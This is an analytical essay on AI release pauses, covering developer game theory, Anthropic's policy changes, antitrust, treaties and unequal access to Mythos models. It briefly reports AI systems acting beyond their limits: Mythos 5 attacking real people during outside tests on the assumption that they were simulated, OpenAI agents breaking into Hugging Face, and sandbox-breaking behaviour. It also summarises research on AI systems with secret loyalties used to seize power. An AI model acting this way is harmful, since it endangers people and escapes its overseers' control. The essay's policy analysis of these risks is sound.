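A developer that releases alone wins most of the customers. If both release, they split the customers and both suffer when criminals misuse the models, so each would prefer that both hold. But in a single round, A does better by releasing whatever B does. By releasing, A gets 5 rather than 3 if B holds, and 2 rather than 1 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 2 each, in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

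They can do better if the game repeats. Suppose each developer holds until somebody releases, after which both release in every round. Let $w$, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to the present one. It could be low because the developer needs money now, or because it doubts that the arrangement will survive. Holding for good is worth $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = 3/(1-w)$. Releasing now brings 5 once and then 2 in every later round. Holding is at least as good when

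$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5 + \frac{2w}{1-w}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-w$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 3w$, so

$$w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A developer that has gone on training in private has something better to release. If we add a fixed stockpile bonus $s$ to the payoff from releasing alone, the 5 becomes $5+s$ and the condition becomes

$$w \ge \frac{2+s}{3+s}$$

The threshold rises to 3/4 with $s=1$ and to 5/6 with $s=3$. If we read $w$ as the chance that the game continues after each round, the developers would have to expect it to last at least three rounds with no stockpile, four with $s=1$ and six with $s=3$.

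The calculation assumes that everyone learns of a release at once, which is realistic for a public launch but not for a private sale. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, the cheat collects 5 twice, and the threshold becomes $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, even with no stockpile.

Assuming a fixed bonus also makes the arrangement look more stable than it would be, since a real stockpile grows. With $w=0.8$, restraint survives only while the bonus $s$ is 2 or less. If both developers can see that the bonus will pass 2 next year, each expects the other to release then and would rather release just before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In practice nobody could forecast the date so exactly, which helps restraint last.

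The model leaves out that there are more than two developers, that they aren't equally strong, and that some may never have agreed to hold. If a developer that never agreed catches up within months, as developers of open-weight models have, holding becomes less worthwhile for the others. Real developers can also release part of a capability, mistake a rival's harmless launch for a breach, forgive a real breach, or ask a government to punish it.

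### What pushes developers to release

A developer that holds a model back has already paid to train it and must keep paying for staff and chips without any revenue from the model. It can still sell its older models until a rival offers something clearly better. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If one of them held back its best model for six months and the others did not, its products would probably fall behind theirs, even if its internal models stayed ahead.

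Amodei writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead when he proposed slowing down, and was preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. A pause that keeps current products on sale and preserves the companies' ranking suits the leader, but a company in second place gives up its chance to overtake. Companies behind the leader may therefore be the first to break a release pause.

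Developers also worry about rivals' progress that they can't see. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave some idea of how much a company can gain from its internal models. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, before Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A rival reading this still wouldn't know how much the next unreleased model was helping.

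The same paper warned that if developers agreed to pause development, "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carried on could inherit the lead. It added that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A release pause allows training, so nobody has to conceal it, but the fear of losing the lead remains. A developer may suspect that a rival is legally pulling ahead and will soon release everything, in which case the developer would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2 by waiting. It may also want to sell its best model to pay for more chips.

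### The growing reward for breakout

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to guard against breakout by keeping the country at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments could react in time if it started to build one. A proposal from September 2026 applies this idea to AI. Regulators would ask how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to one that could take control from humans or help someone cause mass casualties.

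Under the proposal, breakout time should be at least two to three years, mainly because estimates of it are so uncertain. If regulators aim for three years and their estimate is badly wrong, they may still have one year, whereas aiming for one year could leave them only four months.

The breakout time shrinks as development continues, partly because a good AI model helps its developer build the next one. Having half the uranium for a bomb, by contrast, doesn't help anyone enrich the other half faster. Suppose a developer is 24 months of work away from a dangerous capability at today's pace. After a year, 12 months of that work remain, and if its models have doubled the speed of its research by then, the breakout time is six months.

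For this reason the proposal would stop frontier development, limit how many chips anyone can hold, and perhaps destroy the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6. A release pause does none of this, so once a developer has a dangerous capability, the breakout time is just the time needed to give customers access, probably days or weeks.

After a year of holding back, a developer could launch a product a year ahead of anything on sale. But if its rival has been building too, the rival can release its own stockpile, and the first developer may have the market to itself for only a week or two. So the bonus $s$ depends less on the size of a stockpile than on how far it exceeds the rival's. It is largest when one developer is well ahead, or believes it is. It would be different if a state used its stockpile for a cyberattack, because the victim's own stockpile might not undo the damage.

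### Why restraint might hold

Fewer public launches could ease competition between AI companies, because each launch takes customers from other companies and gives them a target to beat. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leader can pull others towards safer practices. Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to lead by example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence too. If he is right, a leader that stopped launching would remove some of that pressure. But silence can also frighten rivals, as the missile scare of the 1950s showed, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger for AI.

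Internal use gives a developer some return on a model it doesn't sell. According to Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Such returns make it easier to afford holding a model back, but they don't make release less tempting, because a company that releases a model can keep using it internally too. The main exception is when chips are scarce, because researchers can't use the chips that serve customers.

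Safety incidents affect the comparison more directly. Suppose that a developer that releases expects to lose $c$ in every round through lawsuits, lost trust or new regulation, whatever its rival does. With no stockpile bonus, the condition for holding becomes

$$w \ge \frac{2-c}{3}$$

A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3, and with a penalty of 2 the developer would keep to the pause even if it cared nothing about the future.

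The Hugging Face break-in changed what company leaders were willing to say. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and said that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman agreed publicly that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's chairman, Demis Hassabis, called Amodei's essay a step towards the right path. However, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so the incident is a better argument for slowing development than for withholding products. An attack by a customer using a newly released model would do more to discourage releases.

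### A company's own pause

In the simplest arrangement, one company decides to hold back. It needs no one else's agreement and can reverse the decision whenever it likes. Anthropic's record shows how competition can affect such a decision.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and deployment. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

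On 24 February 2026, apparently the same day its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found the capability levels too ambiguous to build a public case on. In biology, its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. More thorough laboratory studies took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time the studies finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

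Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions mainly because of competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it fell behind, less responsible developers might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

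The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote, which Anthropic broadened in the policy's second version. The clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This resembles the rule in the game, where each developer holds only as long as the other does. Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A release pause that applied only to "dangerous" models would give every developer a similar reason to find its own models safe.

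Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports that can cover internal models. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some no longer trust AI companies' safety promises at all. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

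This is good evidence that a company may abandon a written promise under competition. It is weaker evidence about a release pause, because the old promise also covered training, and a company that halts training loses its technical lead. Anthropic wrote in June that a unilateral pause in development would merely change who the front-runner was. A company that stopped only its releases could keep its lead while it waited. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview six weeks after dropping the commitment, and paused general releases in November. It was evidently willing to hold models back without a binding promise, but a rival deciding whether to do the same couldn't count on Anthropic to continue.

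Amodei doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough. According to Mathur, he argues that even if most companies followed good standards, one that didn't could put the public at risk.

### An agreement between companies

Companies could try to solve this by promising one another to hold back. That would give each of them some assurance, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the promise may be illegal. An agreement to withhold products looks more like a cartel than an agreement to train models more slowly does, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

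On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. A longer version of the report (Huamani, 2026) adds that the complaint cites *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement in which employees described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

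Public praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of a deal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar behavior alone isn't enough. But if the companies signed an agreement, safety concerns might not make it legal. In 1978 the same court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

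Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. In June, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

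*Coordinated Pausing* considers four ways around the problem. Each developer could pause voluntarily under public pressure, developers could agree on common conditions, or they could all submit to one auditor and pause if any model failed its tests. A law could also require them to pause. The paper names antitrust as a particular obstacle. The legal requirement carries the least antitrust risk for the companies, since they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal, but a legislature would have to pass it.

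Less than two weeks after the lawsuit, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government's involvement may make such cooperation easier to defend in court, but an accord on controls and audits does not commit anyone to withhold a model.

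Even where an industry agreement is legal, a company that stays out can undermine it. If four companies hold back and a fifth does not join, the fifth can sell to all their customers. The members then have to choose between letting it grow and ending the agreement. The more fully the members comply, the more the outsider gains.

### A treaty between states

A treaty would bind governments, which could then pass laws binding every developer on their territory. Those laws would cover domestic developers who had stayed outside the arrangement and would solve most of the antitrust problem. But governments would first have to agree on what starts a release pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, the same questions Anthropic lists for a pause in development. They would also have to define release to cover a state sharing a model with its own army or an ally.

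A government might leave a treaty because it feared an attack, because a new leader disliked the terms, or because its companies had fallen behind. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium at two days' notice. Formal treaties often require longer notice, and even three months would give defenders some time to repair software before a withheld model reached the public.

Good verification doesn't guarantee that a treaty lasts. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Anthropic cites a more encouraging example, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States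 withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

Because the missiles no longer existed, a country that wanted them back had to build them again, which took time and money. Under a release pause, the models would remain on their developers' computers, in daily use and probably improving. Either side could release them as soon as it withdrew.

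## Who holds the capability while the public does not?

During a release pause, some people use the withheld models every day while everyone else has no access. Anthropic's Mythos models are the best case to study. In 2026, access spread from the company's staff to the US government, selected companies and a few public bodies in allied countries.

| Layer | What it could use | First known access |
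|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | Every Mythos model, and stronger ones that Anthropic has not released | 24 February |
| US government | Mythos Preview at the NSA, later Mythos 5.2 for vetted public-sector security teams | Spring |
| Chosen companies | Mythos models, for securing software | 7 April at the latest |
| Allied states | Mythos Preview for British testers, Mythos 5 for the EU's cybersecurity agency | Spring for Britain, September for the EU |
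| Other states | No government access that anyone has reported | None |
| The public | The guarded Fable models | June |

Vetted customers still have an earlier model than the developer's staff. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3, while Anthropic already had Model 4, though he considers the two fairly close in ability.

The US government was in the second layer despite its dispute with Anthropic. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The NSA had Mythos Preview anyway. That spring, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider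 access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, officials feared that Anthropic had too few chips and that more users would limit the government's own access, a concern unrelated to keeping the model away from attackers.

On 30 November, Anthropic gave vetted American public-sector security teams access to Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) adds that approved customers can use it there on work covered by US arms-export rules.

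### Where the chosen organisations are

All eleven outside companies and foundations that Anthropic named at the launch of Project Glasswing are headquartered in the United States. For the wider June expansion, Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the Financial Times, lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, eight countries in continental Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. India is the only one that isn't a rich country, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

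Anthropic explained its choice of partners by how many people an attack on them could affect. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way favours large suppliers in rich countries, because they write the most widely used software.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of how much each tier unlocks, in which Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated attacks:

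| Access | Runs blocked at some point | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access, for investigating incidents and analysing flaws | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised simulated attacks | 0 | 34 |

Specialized Access, the third tier, has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank networks. Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government, which therefore now helps decide which foreign power companies get the strongest version.

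### Banks and central banks

Banks were among the first to object, because a bank without the model might be slower to find its own weaknesses. JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner, and a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been in Glasswing from the start. No European bank was on the launch list. PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* cites a 16 April Bloomberg report that officials and bankers outside the United States were worried about getting less information than their American counterparts.

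Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called on 21 April for all institutions to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reports that European banks could expect access soon. When euro-area finance ministers discussed the model shortly afterwards, no EU government could use it. A senior EU official said that governments were hearing only rumours about it, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*.

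Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, obtained a briefing instead. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) describes an agreement for Anthropic to explain the threats to banks. China belongs to the board, so Chinese officials could learn about the danger from such briefings without getting the model, though how much reached them is unknown.

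India's payments body sought early access with a few banks to look for weaknesses before any wider release, and the country's central bank considered talks with Anthropic, according to Retail Banker International. Organisations in India joined Glasswing in June, but nobody has said which ones.

By mid-July, the few British banks with access to Mythos were mainly the local operations of American lenders, according to Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in banking. Seers reports her interview with Reuters in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Access evidently depended more on the parent company's nationality than on where its customers lived. Rees concluded that Britain should build its own models and strengthen its relationships with AI companies in other countries, including China and France. If other excluded firms do the same, withholding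 the capability will create some of the competitors that eventually make it widely available.

### Europe and Britain

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the longest wait of any public body whose case is well documented. Anthropic offered it access in late May, and the Financial Times named it as a recipient when Glasswing expanded on 2 June. After the US imposed licence controls later that month, Anthropic told ENISA that it could no longer take part. Some other Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, which the American order did not explicitly mention. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* notes that nobody knew the criteria.

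The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, after months of negotiation over the type and scope of that access. This was 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nine days after it released Mythos 5.1. ENISA did not get the newer model, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Sfrijan's *UE obține acces la Mythos 5, cel mai puternic model AI* (2026), which cites AFP.

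AISI, the British government's testing institute, was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos. But by the end of August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for this. Later that month, the press reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until an American review was finished.

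The White House reversed its decision in October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, The Telegraph). AISI then tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident the access would continue but said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

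Neither body was a likely attacker, so the delays probably did little to prevent misuse. The American government had some reason to fear wider distribution. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) mentions reported concerns that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. But excluding an allied testing institute also removes a check on the model. During AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often assumed without good reason that its targets were simulated. They also found similar behaviour in other companies' models, a finding that is useful to every developer. But the incident would not have happened without the outside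 tests, so sharing a model with testers has its own risk.

### China's response

China is not among the governments to which American companies have given access, and Chinese commentators suspect that calls for restraint are meant to keep it that way. After Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, the state-run *Global Times* called its proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto Romero, who quotes the article in his newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but gives no source.

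*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an earlier Chinese analysis from Fudan University, examines the development pause that Anthropic raised in June. It argues that safety warnings also advertise the company's technical lead to investors and that a pause would raise barriers for newcomers. It also points out that companies could say they had slowed down while continuing to improve their internal models. A release pause explicitly allows this internal work, so a Chinese official might well see it as an agreement for American companies to build a lead in private.

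Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives some support to that reading. It argues that the new hacking abilities are another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese bank uses much of the same software as an American one and has just as much interest in repairing it. But a government that expects American agencies to use Mythos against it has little reason to accept a pause that leaves the model in those agencies' hands. Chinese suspicion does not disprove the danger of releasing such models. Chinese companies can impose restrictions too, as Moonshot did when it weakened the hacking skills of its own model.

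China has also moved to control its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft works as follows:

- A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
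- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.
- Most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to the commerce ministry, which gave preventing misuse as one of its aims.

Exporters have to register in advance until a final list takes effect (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, October 2026).

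The Chinese draft would control the technology but not hosted use. The American order in June went further by cutting off foreign customers who only sent prompts to a model on Anthropic's computers. The Chinese draft is milder for a country without its own frontier developer, but it would still give Beijing some power over which models that country could run itself. Turning to Chinese suppliers, as Rees suggested, would therefore replace some of Britain's dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing.

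### The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is the best-known agreement that lets some states keep a dangerous capability while others go without. It recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets international inspectors check its nuclear material.

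In return, these countries keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that can help them with it promise to do so. All members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Release pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the capability | Five named states | Any developer that already has it |
| What the others give up | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Nothing formally, but they can't buy access |
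| Whom inspectors need to check | Mainly states without weapons | Developers holding unreleased models |
| Peaceful uses | A right written into the treaty | Whatever the developer chooses to sell or share |
| Giving up the capability | A promise to negotiate, with no deadline | No promise, and the stockpile can grow |

The treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. Disarmament was much slower. The number of warheads worldwide kept rising until the mid-1980s, when it reached around 70,000, and about 12,000 remain. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because they were tired of waiting for disarmament.

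AI capabilities spread much faster than nuclear weapons. A country with enough chips may need only months to get an open-weight model comparable to the best commercial models, without signing any agreement. It therefore has less reason than non-nuclear states had in 1968 to accept a permanent division between countries that have the capability and countries that don't. But it also has less to lose by waiting, if the wait is short.

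For people without access to the model, the main benefit of a release pause is protection from attackers who would otherwise use the model against them. They also get repaired software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a hospital in Kenya gets the same update as one in California.

This second benefit is smaller than it first appears, because patches to shared software don't fix code that only one hospital or government uses. Some Glasswing members together reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, while Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. About 96% of these flaws were in members' systems, which include software used worldwide, such as browsers and operating systems, but also private code.

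An analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days, which the company says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Organizations without access to the model miss out on such reviews, and nobody in California is likely to do one for Kenya's tax system. A release pause could correct this imbalance if developers also offered scanning and practical help, but a pause doesn't in itself require them to.

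### Could exclusive access help someone seize power?

Most coups need many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of the units they relied on refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

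Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The people who build a system could give it a secret loyalty that survives when a government starts using it. A few senior people in a company or government could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and use it to gain enough power to stage a coup.

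A small calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose a plot needs $m$ people, each of whom would agree with independent probability $q$. The chance that nobody refuses is

$$P = q^m$$

With $q = 0.5$, the chance that all 20 people needed for a plot agree to take part is about one in a million. If AI does the work of 17 of them, the chance that the other three agree is one in eight. Real plotters choose people they trust, and those people influence one another, so the actual numbers would differ, but the chance still rises steeply as fewer people are able to refuse.

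A release pause most directly affects exclusive access, because it reserves the best models for the people who already have them. It may also make a model's secret loyalties harder to find, since fewer outsiders can test a model that never leaves the company. It does not make the military adopt AI, so it does not by itself remove the soldiers who might refuse orders.

Today's models probably fall short of what Davidson and colleagues have in mind. In April, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, but taking over a country requires much more than hacking. Several companies also have models of similar strength, so no group has sole access to this level of capability. The danger would be greater if one company pulled far ahead during a long pause, especially if its government helped choose who got access.

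Restricted access already gives some companies a less dramatic kind of power, which does not require anyone to plan a coup or even to act in bad faith. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as helping to decide which security teams can use the best tools. A security firm with Mythos can offer its clients something that a competitor without it cannot.

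### Why unequal access may be justified

Wide access is risky because some people who get a hacking tool will attack others with it. Even careful organisations add risk, since an intruder or a dishonest employee at any of them might misuse the model. Suppose that each organisation has an independent 1% chance a month of letting this happen. The chance of at least one such incident in a month is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, with 50 organisations, and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a developer might admit partners slowly even if it trusts every one of them.

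Anthropic adds an argument about timing. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. If little time remains before then, the maintainers of the most widely used code should get the model first, because a month of access for a browser developer can protect far more people than a month for a small bank.

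This is a good argument for an order of priority, but it comes from a company with a commercial interest in controlling who buys its product, and it doesn't justify every exclusion that happened. It supports giving Mythos to Microsoft before a German bank, but not giving it to an American bank months before a German one, unless the American bank's software is more important to everyone else.

The fear of attackers and the fear of a coup are also easier to reconcile than they look. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, which doesn't require giving them to everybody. A legislature's own experts, an allied testing institute and a rival security company could all have a model without a criminal being able to get it on request. Each additional holder would add some risk of a leak but make it harder for one small group to use the model unwatched.

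### Ways to share more fairly

Publishing the selection criteria would take little effort and could have prevented some of the ill feeling in Europe. The October tiers were an improvement, because Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security teams apply for a level of access that suits their work. However, existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without fresh approval for the models they already used, while newcomers face the review with the US government. Applicants would be better protected if Anthropic had to explain refusals and let someone independent reconsider them. In April, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work.

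Access for allied and poorer states is harder, because it depends on the US government as well as the developer. An agreement could promise allied testers the same version at the same time as American testers, which would have prevented the gap in access to Mythos 5.1. Poorer countries would also need money to use Mythos 5.2, which costs $40 per million output tokens, and to pay engineers to check and repair what it finds. A regional security centre might be a practical way to serve several countries, and would also mean fewer places to protect.

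Developers can also share results without sharing the model. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning service, now runs on Mythos 5.2, and customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The service scans a customer's code, watches for changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the flaws. This is probably the most useful remedy for ordinary organisations, since it gives them much of the defensive benefit and makes misuse harder. But the customer has to show its code to an American company, which a foreign defence ministry may refuse to do. Anthropic would also need to confirm that the customer owns the code, or an attacker could submit someone else's.

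A time limit would address the fear that temporary exclusivity will become permanent. A six-month limit starting when Mythos Preview was announced would have expired on 7 October, the day after Anthropic opened its three tiers. But if the limit applied to a named model, a developer could comply by handing over a version it had already superseded, which is roughly what ENISA received in September. The limit would have to apply to a level of capability, such as a score on a hacking test, and both sides would have to agree on the test.

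A fixed date is also a poor guide to danger. Six months may be plenty for repairing a browser but far too little for power stations, and there may be no safe date for widening access to a model that can help with biological weapons. A better rule might widen access after six months to vetted organisations in every participating country, unless the developer can show an independent reviewer why it should not. Qualified outsiders would no longer have to prove that they deserve the model, and a developer with good evidence of danger could still withhold it.

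## Which other arrangements would narrow the gap?

Widening access after a fixed time would limit the gap between the models staff use and those the public can use by moving the release date. Other proposals change the timing of earlier steps, such as when training starts or when staff may use the model. To compare them, suppose a company finishes a new model every 100 days. It starts training one on day 0 and finishes on day 100, when staff begin using it, including for research on its successor. The public gets it on day 200, when staff are moving on to the next one, so the company is always one model ahead.

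The research gap in the table runs from the day a model first helps build its successor until the day that model, not the successor, is generally released. The 14-day, 60-day, 90-day and six-week figures come from real proposals, and the other delays are invented.

| Rule | Staff use begins | Research use begins | General release | Gap in days | Research gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
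| Release pause of 180 days | 100 | 100 | 380 | 280 | 280 |
| Release and internal use both 180 days later | 280 | 280 | 380 | 100 | 100 |
| Release before research use | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 14-day wait before research use | 100 | 114 | 200 | 100 | 86 |
| 60-day wait | 100 | 160 | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| 90-day wait | 100 | 190 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Training starts six weeks later | 142 | 142 | 242 | 100 | 100 |
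| Failed safety test on day 100, then a 60-day stop | 160 | 160 | 260 | 100 | 100 |
| Training reaches an agreed limit on day 60, then a 120-day stop | 220 | 220 | 320 | 100 | 100 |
| Company describes the model when staff use begins | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Every rule except the release pause leaves the gap for this model at 100 days. But delaying internal use still lets the public catch up for a while, because the company's previous model goes on sale on day 100 and staff have nothing better until they get the new one. The public stays level with staff for 42 days if training starts six weeks late, and for 120 days under the agreed limit.

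### Slowing internal use along with release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post giving its author's personal views, tentatively recommends that a company delay release only if it also slows development and internal use. The main reason is that a model doing AI research inside the company may determine its successors' goals. For models nearly or fully able to automate AI research, a footnote recommends release before the company uses them for that research, so that outsiders can see what such a model can do before it has built anything. According to the post, giving access only to selected partners would miss most of this benefit.

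Releasing first also gives rivals a research tool, which the post considers plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. Rivals could distil the model or use it to automate their own research, so dangerous models might arrive sooner and the leader would have less time to be careful. The post suggests safeguards that block frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun to use. But a company could then sell a version that refuses to do AI research while using an unguarded version for its own. The public would learn a lot about the model's other abilities but little about its ability to do AI research, which is what prompted the rule.

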